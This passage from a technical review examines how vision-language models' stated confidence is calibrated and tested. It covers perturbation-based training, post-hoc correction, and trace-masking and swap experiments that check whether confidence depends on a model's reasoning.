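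The paper's most striking result is 42.4% accuracy on Math-Vision, from a system that samples several answers, weighs them by confidence, and gets help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the gain comes from these steps rather than from the confidence training, since the same system reached 38.0% without that training.

### Training on damaged images

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, trained models to change their stated confidence. Two other networks located the object that a question was about, such as a steak on a plate. The researchers then added noise to the object alone. The amount depended on a target confidence $c$, chosen in advance:

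$$T_c=T_{\max}\left(1-\frac{c}{100}\right)$$

$T_c$ is the number of rounds of noise, up to a maximum of $T_{\max}$. A target confidence of 100% adds no noise to the steak in the image, and a target of 0% adds the most. The model first learned to state the target when asked how certain it was of an answer, and then to prefer the target to its opposite, for example 80% to 20%.

The table shows results for the hardest part of POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present in an image. Correlation measures how closely stated confidence rises and falls with internal confidence, and a value of 1 means the two are in exactly the same order.

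| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 0.548 | 0.441 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.477 | 0.395 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| InternVL2 | 0.185 | 0.129 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.379 | 0.240 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

All four models improved, but two still had an ECE of about 0.4. Before training, Qwen2-VL gave its highest stated confidence to the correct answer on only 4% of these yes-or-no questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of what it learned may have been simply how to respond to the confidence question.

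The main weakness of this method is that it sets confidence targets by the amount of noise, without measuring how much the noise reduced accuracy. A model may recognise a lightly speckled steak every time, or guess it from the plate and cutlery, and still learn to state 70% confidence.

*Just how sure are you?* avoids this problem in its training for medical questions by measuring accuracy first. The model answers each question in four versions, with the original image or a black one, and with the original answer options or altered ones. It gives ten responses to each version, and the share of correct ones is its accuracy $a$. For two versions $j$ and $k$ that differ in only one respect, the training penalises

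$$\big[(c_j-c_k)-(a_j-a_k)\big]^2$$

where $c$ is stated confidence. If the model is right 80% of the time with the scan and 50% without it, its confidence should fall by 30 percentage points. If the black image makes no difference to accuracy, confidence should not fall at all. A drop from 95% to 65% would satisfy this penalty in the first case although both figures are too high, so a separate term pulls each figure towards the measured accuracy.

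The researchers chose black images over noise because they could not be sure that noise would hide the relevant details. The amount of noise that makes a diagnosis impossible differs between X-rays and retinal photographs, and judging it takes an expert.

They trained two small models on questions from OmniMedVQA and tested them on that benchmark and two others:

| Model | Benchmark | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
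|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | OmniMedVQA | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| | PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| | MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OmniMedVQA | 0.381 | 0.136 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| | PMC-VQA | 0.504 | 0.058 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| | MedXpertQA | 0.790 | 0.314 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.416 to 0.155 for MedGemma and from 0.558 to 0.169 for Qwen2-VL. MedGemma's ECE got slightly worse on OmniMedVQA, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, which matters more for referral.

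On MedXpertQA, the hardest benchmark, confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC near 0.5. Because confidence was lower, showing only answers with a confidence of at least 6 out of 10 would mean MedGemma gave 25 wrong recommendations per 100 patients instead of 76. But this threshold would hold back answers almost at random, so it would remove right answers in about the same proportion.

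Training without the penalty on differences between versions reduced MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA from 0.93 to 0.74, so comparing versions helped that model. Qwen2-VL's AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. An existing method that trains confidence on unaltered questions reached 0.86 with Qwen2-VL, so most of that model's improvement did not require damaged images.

### Correcting confidence after the answer

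A developer can also adjust a model's confidence figures afterwards, without changing the model. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. All were overconfident, and larger models were no less so. Qwen3-VL-2B's average confidence, measured by agreement across repeated answers, was 86%, while its accuracy was 56%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the figures were 95% and 65%.

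The researchers used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong and uses it to convert each confidence figure into an estimated probability that the answer is right. This reduced the average ECE of stated confidence in the models with seven or eight billion parameters from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed options and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. The remaining error was larger, at about 0.10 for both kinds of question, when measured using bins with equal numbers of answers. The AUROC did not change, because the curve doesn't change the order of the answers.

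To change the order, Byun and colleagues added information from a weakened image. The model answered each question ten times with the original scan and ten times with a slightly altered copy that kept its medical content. By contrasting the meanings of the two sets of answers, they calculated a hallucination score $h$, which is higher when an answer seems less grounded in the scan. They combined it with the original confidence $c$:

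$$\text{new confidence}=\sigma(a\,c+b\,h+d)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted $a$, $b$ and $d$ to marked answers. On open questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.61 to 0.74 for InternVL3-8B. On questions with fixed options, the gains were small, and LLaVA-NeXT-7B got slightly worse. The method needs 20 extra responses per question, but it applies the weakened image to the case that someone is about to decide, where it is most useful.

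Dang and colleagues instead combined stated and internal confidence. Their formula also uses the agreement between the two figures and how sharply the model's probabilities favour one option. A final step shifts all the scores so that their average equals the model's accuracy. The results for four open models on MMMU-Pro were:

| Model | ECE: stated | Internal | Combined | AUROC: stated | Internal | Combined |
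|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.419 | 0.514 | 0.024 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.477 | 0.355 | 0.106 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.284 | 0.395 | 0.219 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 0.372 | 0.265 | 0.085 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The combined score had a much lower ECE than either source, but in three of the four models it ranked answers worse than stated confidence alone. For selective answering, InternVL3.5-8B's original stated confidence would be more useful, even though its ECE was 17 times as high. The final shift partly explains the contrast, because it can lower the ECE without adding information about individual answers. The shift also requires knowing the model's accuracy on the images in question, which nobody knows for a new kind of image.

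Both corrections give the user a better confidence estimate by treating the model's stated figure as one piece of evidence among others, but they don't make the model's own report more faithful.

### Whether artificial damage resembles real uncertainty

A sharp X-ray can show a fracture so fine that specialists disagree about it. The uncertainty comes from the fracture itself, not from noise in the image. A model could adjust its confidence perfectly when images are speckled or darkened but still state 95% confidence on every sharp but ambiguous X-ray. Good results in a degradation test therefore do not show that a model's confidence follows other kinds of uncertainty.

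Bad results on this test are more informative than good ones. Underexposed photographs are common, and a model that states 87% confidence on photographs it cannot read has failed, even if it handles fine fractures well. However, Ferdous darkened the photographs with software, and photographs taken in poor light with a real camera might lead to different errors.

The objection is weaker for training, because the trained models also improved on undamaged images. MedGemma's ECE on PMC-VQA fell by more than three quarters, even though the model had trained on another benchmark. Zhao and colleagues found no improvement when they repeated their training without damaging the images, so the models learned something from the noise that carried over to undamaged images. It did not carry over to MedXpertQA, where the ranking was at chance level.

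Testing more kinds of image damage will not establish that a model's stated confidence can be trusted. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) points out that nobody can test every situation in which a medical model might fail, so a practical system would need uncertainty estimates that also flag unforeseen failures.

### Telling evidence from noise

A model trained to lower its confidence on noisy images may learn only to detect noise. Its confidence would then track the amount of blur, as in the last column of the invented table at the start of this section. Du and colleagues' reward and Zhao and colleagues' targets directly encourage this. The penalty in *Just how sure are you?* discourages it because confidence has to match the measured change in accuracy, but a model could still learn to report low confidence whenever the picture is black.

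Du and colleagues trained the model with noise only, yet the score also fell when they covered parts of the image or changed the viewpoint. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the model learned to react only to noise, but it may still have learned to react to anything unusual.

Zhao and colleagues also found that training with noise on the object improved calibration, whereas training with noise over the whole image did not. This does not show what the model learned, because it could easily detect a noisy patch in an otherwise clean photograph without assessing whether the object is still recognisable.

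Better controls would separate damage from loss of evidence. In the graph task, suppose that the picture has a company logo in one corner:

| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Confidence based on the evidence | Confidence based on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise over a capacity that limits the flow | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| The same noise over the logo | Holds | Holds | Falls |
| The capacity neatly erased, with no visible noise | Falls | Falls | Holds |

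The usual experiment, in the first row, cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the other rows can. The noisy areas should have the same size and strength, and the tester should compare the difference in confidence between the first two rows with the difference in accuracy. If accuracy is 50% with noise over the capacity and 90% with noise over the logo, confidence should differ by about 40 percentage points. A model that responds only to noise would state the same confidence in both cases.

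The irrelevant area must be irrelevant to the question, as the logo is, and not just to the answer. An arrow with plenty of unused capacity is a poor choice, even though its exact number does not affect the answer. A model that cannot read the number cannot rule out that it is small enough to limit the flow, so some loss of confidence would be reasonable.

An even stricter control uses two questions about a single damaged picture. In a photograph with noise over a steak but not over the glass beside it, the tester asks what is on the plate and what is in the glass. Both questions are about the same noisy image, so detecting noise alone would not explain why a model states less confidence about the steak than about the glass.

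## Testing whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning

A single confidence score doesn't show whether a model's uncertainty comes from reading the image or from reasoning about it. In the graph task, the uncertainty might be about whether a smudged capacity is a 1 or a 7, or, if every number is easy to read, about whether the model added the right ones. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained models to give separate confidence scores for perception and reasoning. This greatly improved calibration, but later tests of the same models suggest that their confidence depends only weakly on the reasoning trace.

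### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

The trained model describes what it sees, reasons to an answer, and rates each part from 0 to 10. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, give a visual confidence $c_v$ and a reasoning confidence $c_r$. Their harmonic mean is the overall confidence:

$$\Phi=\frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v+c_r}$$

The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, which makes sense because an answer usually needs both steps to be right. However, it is not the probability that both are right, which would be 0.27 if the two were independent.

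Xiao and colleagues trained the models by reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}-2\,(\Phi-y)^2-0.4\,(c_v-s)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, $R_{\text{acc}}$ equals $y$, and $s$ is a target for visual confidence. The squared penalty on $\Phi$ encourages the model to state a confidence that matches its accuracy. If its answers are right 70% of the time, an overall confidence of 1 gives an average penalty of 0.30 before weighting, while 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.21.

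The visual target is harder to set, because nobody had labelled the model's descriptions as right or wrong. Having Gemini 3 Pro judge them would have cost $43,200 per training cycle. Xiao and colleagues instead calculated a signal from the model's own probabilities:

$$S=\log D-\log H$$

$D$ measures how much the word probabilities in the description change when the experimenter masks 80% of the image patches. It is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. $H$ is the average entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible words. $S$ is therefore high when a description depends on the image and the model concentrates its probability on a few words.

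Confidence and dependence on the image could each mislead if used alone. A model can assign high confidence to a description it would have written without the image, or depend on the image but be uncertain between two readings of it. In a check on 1,500 image descriptions, the combined signal separated those that Gemini 3 Pro judged correct from the rest with an AUROC of 0.746.

The signal still has two weaknesses. A model that confidently misreads an 8 as an 18 because of how the picture looks would have a high $D$ and a low $H$, so its target would be high. The method also rescales $S$ relative to the other descriptions in the same training batch, which keeps the average target near 0.5 however accurately the model reads images. So a model trained on this target can learn which descriptions deserve more confidence than others, but not how often its descriptions are right.

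### What the separate scores achieved

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 problems and tested it on 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematical and other visual reasoning. They also trained versions without some parts of the method:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| One confidence score | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
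| Two scores with the visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

The full method also adjusts the penalties on individual words of the description by up to 10%, so that it penalizes visually uncertain words in poor responses more heavily.

Splitting the score did not help without the visual target, and most of the fall in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 had already come from training with one score. Better accuracy could account for roughly two thirds of the fall. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%, and the same confidence at 72.7% accuracy would give an ECE of about 0.21. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence figures became more informative.

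Xiao and colleagues also removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. The trained model's average confidence dropped from 0.834 to 0.218, while the untrained model's dropped only from 0.926 to 0.698. Training made confidence far more sensitive to a missing image. But the model wrote a new trace each time, so its confidence may have responded to the missing image directly or to the trace's description of the image as missing. Separating these possibilities requires changing the trace while keeping the image the same.

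### Swapping parts of the trace

Yang and colleagues tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. They used the four- and eight-billion-parameter models from *VL-Calibration* and the Qwen3-VL models that Xiao and colleagues had started from. In one experiment, they replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative, then compared the model's probabilities for each confidence score from 0 to 10.

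To measure the change, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, if they do not overlap. Yang and colleagues counted a divergence of 0.1 or less as almost no change. The table gives the share of comparisons with so little change on four mathematics benchmarks:

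| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

They conclude that stated confidence is largely independent of the trace, and that calibration training can make it more so.

The results for descriptions and reasoning don't support that conclusion. The instructions for writing the alternatives required a new description to be consistent with the image and keep the same final answer, and new reasoning to reach the same answer by another route. Two accurate descriptions of a graph warrant the same confidence, so swapping one for the other should barely change a well-behaved model's confidence. Replacing the answer is a better test, although two wrong answers may also warrant the same low confidence.

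The comparison between the trained and untrained models is also uneven. For the trained model, Yang and colleagues averaged the divergences of its visual and reasoning scores. If a new description changes only the visual score, which is how *VL-Calibration* is meant to work, averaging halves the measured change. A divergence of 0.18 in the visual score and 0 in the reasoning score becomes 0.09, which is below the threshold.

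The threshold can also miss real changes. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of giving a score of 9 and a 10% chance of giving a 5, and a swap changes these to 60% and 40%. Average confidence falls from 0.86 to 0.74, but the divergence is only about 0.06. Conversely, a model that switches from always giving 9 to always giving 8 produces the maximum divergence.

### Hiding the trace

Yang and colleagues then hid parts of the trace from the model while leaving the image, the question and the answer visible. The hidden tokens kept their places in the sequence, but tokens after the trace could no longer attend to them. Average confidence fell modestly as the hidden share increased from 0% to 75%, then rose again when the researchers hid the whole trace. They saw this rise in every model they checked, including versions trained with two other calibration methods.

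A model that bases its confidence on its reasoning may not lose confidence steadily as more of the reasoning trace is hidden. Each token's vector contains information from the tokens before it, so the visible part of the trace can carry much of what the hidden part contributed. Kumaran and colleagues traced a flow of this kind in Gemma 3 27B. Information about confidence passed from the answer's tokens to the position just after the answer, and from there to the place where the model gave its rating. With 25% or even 75% of the trace hidden, information from the hidden part could still reach the rating in a similar way.

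Hiding the entire trace closes these routes but creates an input that a model never receives in normal use, in which the answer follows a long stretch of hidden text. The model may then treat it as an ordinary question with a short answer and give its usual confidence. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a related problem in models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation. Disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change the models' behaviour, so simple comparisons greatly overestimated how much they depended on the content of the reasoning. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text showed a smaller but reliable dependence.

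Format could bias the masking test in either direction. Replacing the reasoning trace with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the change in stated confidence comes from losing the content.

### Confidence after "wait"

A trace can also contain expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". Yang and colleagues found at least one such phrase in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL-4B's traces and 57.2% of VL-Calibration-4B's. They cut each of these traces just before such a phrase and again after the sentence that followed, attached the same final answer to both versions, and compared the confidence scores.

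Qwen3-VL's confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. The calibrated model's confidence changed by more than that in about half of cases, but it did not consistently fall. In one example, Qwen3-VL's reasoning showed hesitation six times and reached a wrong answer, yet its stated confidence was 9 out of 10.

However, confidence should not always fall after a hesitation. If a model in the graph task writes "Wait, that capacity is 7, not 1", it has corrected a mistake, and its confidence in an answer based on the 7 should rise. Averaging over all hesitations mixes such corrections with unresolved doubts. The researchers may also attach an answer that the trace had not yet reached when they cut it.

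The word "wait" is an unreliable sign of doubt in text-only models too. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) searched the reasoning of seven such models for phrases associated with internal confidence. Some phrases containing "wait" were associated with higher confidence, and others, which pointed to a possible mistake, with lower confidence. It is unclear whether the phrases cause the difference. Telling Phi-4 mini to avoid phrases associated with high confidence cut its ECE from 0.285 to 0.128, but telling it to use them lowered it almost as much, to 0.132.

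A more informative test would group the model's hesitations by what follows them. Stated confidence should fall when the model reaches a problem it can't fix, and recover when it reaches the right number.

### Two Trajectory-Grounding Scores

Yang and colleagues turned the masking and swap tests into two measures, which they call Trajectory-Grounding Scores. Both use average confidence, weighted by the model's probability for each score:

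$$\mu(C)=\sum_{c=0}^{10}\frac{c}{10}\,P(C=c)$$

The self score compares average confidence when the model can read its own trace $\tau$ with average confidence when the whole trace is hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(C\mid\tau)-\mu(C\mid\tau_{\text{hidden}})\big]$$

The pair score uses traces written by other models. Qwen2.5-VL-72B received each question with its correct answer and wrote a good trace. The researchers then made three flawed copies, each with one error. One copy contained a false observation, such as a wrong count or colour. Another contained a faulty reasoning step but kept the right answer, and the third replaced only the answer with a wrong one. For the description, the score is

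$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{vision}}=\operatorname{mean}\left(m_{\text{accurate}}-m_{\text{flawed}}\right)$$

where $m_{\text{accurate}}$ is the model's average confidence $\mu(C)$ on a question when the trace contains the accurate description, and $m_{\text{flawed}}$ is its average confidence when the trace contains the flawed one. The reasoning and the answer stay the same. The scores for reasoning and answers work in the same way, and the overall pair score is the average of all three. A positive score means that the model gives higher confidence to the good version.

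The averages over ten benchmarks, with 18,295 examples for each kind of error, were:

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Self score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Training the 8B model cut its ECE by four fifths, but both of its Trajectory-Grounding Scores also fell. A planted error lowered the calibrated model's confidence by only 6.5 percentage points on average. Errors in the description had the least effect across the methods and both model sizes. The changes are less clear for the 4B model, because the 95% confidence interval for its self score after training runs from −0.037 to 0.013, and the intervals for the two pair scores overlap widely.

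Calibration also improved less outside the reasoning benchmarks. On GQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, training lowered the 8B model's AUROC from 0.610 to 0.600 and its pair score from 0.145 to 0.011, and raised the 4B model's ECE from 0.200 to 0.223. These results fit Yang and colleagues' suggestion that a model can lower its ECE by learning how often it is right on familiar kinds of problem. They don't prove it, since any training on reasoning problems might transfer poorly to questions about photographs.

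### What a low score can mean

A model that makes good use of its trace can still have a negative self score. Suppose that a model's confidence is 0.7 when its trace is hidden. On half of the questions the reasoning goes smoothly and raises its confidence to 0.9. On the other half it reveals a serious problem and lowers it to 0.3. The average change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)+\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.4)=-0.1$$

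This model depends heavily on its reasoning, but its self score suggests that it does not. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, would be 0.3 and would reveal the dependence. Calibration training penalises overconfidence, so some of the fall from 0.079 to −0.018 might come from a model learning to doubt itself when its reasoning goes badly. A tester could also calculate the AUROC with the trace visible and then with it hidden. If the trace helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones, the AUROC should be lower when the trace is hidden.

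The pair score is harder to dismiss because it has a correct direction, but its ideal value isn't 1. The researchers planted errors in the description or the reasoning but left the right answer in place, so confidence in the answer should fall only as far as the error makes that answer less likely to be right. A model that can check the answer another way may have good reason to stay confident. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the visual score from *VL-Calibration*, which is supposed to rate the description and so should fall if the description contains a false count, whatever the answer is.

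Some planted errors were also hard to detect. Planting an error changed a median of 1.6% of a description's words. When InternVL3.5-8B compared the two versions side by side, it picked the flawed one in 72% to 76% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming it guessed whenever it missed the error, it detected only about half of the errors. A model that detected half of them and lowered its confidence by 20 percentage points each time would get a pair score of 0.10, not far above the results in the table. The scores therefore depend on both how well a model detects errors and how much it lowers its confidence when it detects one.

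A model may also judge its answer from the image instead of the trace. If it is asked how many dogs are in a photograph, it can check the photograph again, and it should ignore a trace that miscounts them. Confidence can also carry information that the written argument lacks. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on factual questions where what they knew conflicted with what they were told. Their written arguments were similar whichever way they decided, but on obscure facts their self-rated confidence correlated weakly (0.134) with whether they had known the fact.

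The model is less likely to be rechecking the image on problems in most of the ten benchmarks. It can't read the maximum flow directly off a graph, so the intermediate sums in its trace are important evidence about the answer. Even where rechecking the image would work, these tests don't show that the model did it. A tester could keep the trace fixed and replace the image with one that makes the answer wrong. If confidence falls, the model is using the image. If confidence stays the same in this test and also when the tester plants an error in the trace, neither the image nor the trace explains it.

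All of these results come from small, closely related models. Yang and colleagues also tested InternVL3.5-8B, which had a self score of 0.046 and a pair score of 0.069, but its language model is Qwen3-8B. The results may not hold for much larger models or for those from other developers.

### The precedent in text-only models

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found that stated confidence in text-only models may barely depend on the answer. They paired the same question with up to 30 different answers and compared the confidence that Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B gave to each. Most of the Jensen–Shannon divergences between the confidence distributions were close to zero.

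They then trained models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The training rewarded a large difference between the two sets of confidence probabilities, higher confidence in the right answer, and average confidences that add up to 1. A model that gives 0.9 to the right answer should give 0.1 to the wrong one. When the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding, the original models mostly stayed confident, but the trained models became much less confident.

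Calibration also improved. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Gemma's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.062 and its AUROC rose from 0.527 to 0.774, with almost no change in accuracy. On MMLU, which was not part of the training, its ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.056. Making confidence depend on the answer can therefore help, but an existing method that trains confidence to match whether answers are right gave Gemma a higher AUROC on both tests (0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.757 on MMLU).

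In some models, stated confidence does depend on the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the vectors of the answer's tokens in Gemma 3 27B with averages, its stated confidence fell from high to the lowest category. This shows that the model used information about the answer, but not that it could judge whether the answer was right. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies components of text-only models that inflate stated confidence, and reports that they respond to the answer a model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, five open models hardly distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones that the researchers supplied, and tended to favour their own wrong answers.

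These findings are consistent with each other if a model's confidence falls when the answer is missing or garbled but stays nearly the same when a plausible wrong answer replaces a right one. Confidence helps in deciding which cases to refer to a person only if it depends on whether the answer is correct.

### How reasoning commits a model to its answer

Reasoning affects internal confidence differently, because the trace usually settles the answer before the model writes it in the answer field. Welch and colleagues call this "implicit answer conditioning". A high token probability in the answer field may therefore show only that the answer matches the trace.

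Probability theory shows why agreement between repeated answers can remain useful. For an input $x$, an answer $a$ and the possible traces $r$,

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose that in the graph task, six out of ten traces conclude that the flow is 12 and four conclude that it is 14. Once a trace has reached its conclusion, the model gives that answer with 99% probability. Reading the token probabilities after a single trace therefore gives 0.99, but the overall probability of 12 is about 0.60, which can be estimated by sampling several traces.

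Welch and colleagues compared how well the measures ranked right answers above wrong ones, using the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B without and then with step-by-step reasoning. In the self-check, the model judges its own answer, and the score comes from the probability of "yes".

| Test | Accuracy | Answer probability | Self-check | Agreement |
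|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.71 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.47 → 0.44 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions in the image | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| MathVista (mathematics) | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Reasoning made answer probabilities a worse guide to correctness on every test. Agreement between runs became a better guide on three tests, and a much better one on the two where reasoning also raised accuracy. It became a worse guide on pet breeds, where reasoning did not help the model. Overall, agreement is the most reliable of the three measures when the model reasons, but it can't detect a misreading that recurs in every run.

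A masking experiment gives more direct evidence that the trace causes the problem. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions on which the model's trace mentioned its final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210, so damage to the text explains little of the effect.

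Longer traces went with lower confidence, so trace length is not the explanation either. Results on MathVista were similar, except that masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, possibly because it removed steps that the calculation needed.

### Why reasoning models can still state better-calibrated confidence

Token probabilities and stated confidence are different signals, so the inflated token probabilities don't contradict Xuan and colleagues' finding that o3 and o4-mini, which reason with images, often state better-calibrated confidence than other models. A model can generate the token "12" with 99% probability and then write "70%" as its confidence.

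They also used different metrics. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without reasoning, with an internal confidence of 0.8 on each right answer and 0.5 on each wrong one. Its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1, but the ECE is 0.32. With reasoning, it answers 80 correctly, and its internal confidence is 0.97 every time. The ECE improves to 0.17 and the AUROC drops to 0.5, so the confidence is better calibrated but no longer helps identify which answers to trust.

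Higher accuracy also lowers the ECE of an overconfident model, even if its confidence figures stay the same. The self-check results from Welch and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. With reasoning, the ECE of the self-check fell in all four models compared on MathVista and on the MMMU-Pro images, where accuracy mostly rose, but it increased in all four on OK-VQA, where accuracy fell. However, the self-check is a token probability rather than a stated figure, so it is only a rough substitute for what Xuan and colleagues measured.

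The model comparisons also differ. Welch and colleagues mainly compared the same open model with and without a request to reason, while Xuan and colleagues compared different models, including closed ones whose training is unknown. In Welch and colleagues' one comparison of a model with a version trained to reason, the self-check's ranking score on MathVista fell from 0.47 to 0.29, while the score for agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.77.

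How researchers ask for confidence may also matter. Welch and colleagues cite text-only work by Yoon and colleagues (2025), in which slow, deliberate reasoning improved the calibration of self-reported confidence. According to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Yoon and colleagues' prompt told the model to assess its confidence by "evaluating your thinking process so far". Such a request could lead a model to use its trace more than a bare request for a percentage would.

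The token probabilities of a fixed answer change with the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, their average AUROC rose from 0.568 after a bare question to 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.702, which was better than token probabilities in the first context and worse in the second. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar problem in two text-only reasoning models. How faithful their traces seemed depended mainly on the measure of internal confidence used for comparison, and showed no simple relationship with trace length.

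The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither shows that stated confidence comes from the reasoning. o3's low ECE doesn't show whether its confidence would fall if someone planted a wrong sum in its trace. Outsiders can't run the masking test on a closed model, because it requires control over the model's attention. They could still run a version of the pair test by giving the model a written solution to the graph task with either the correct sum or a wrong one, asking many times for its confidence in each version, and comparing the averages. That would show how the model rates a solution it is given, which may differ from how it rates its own.
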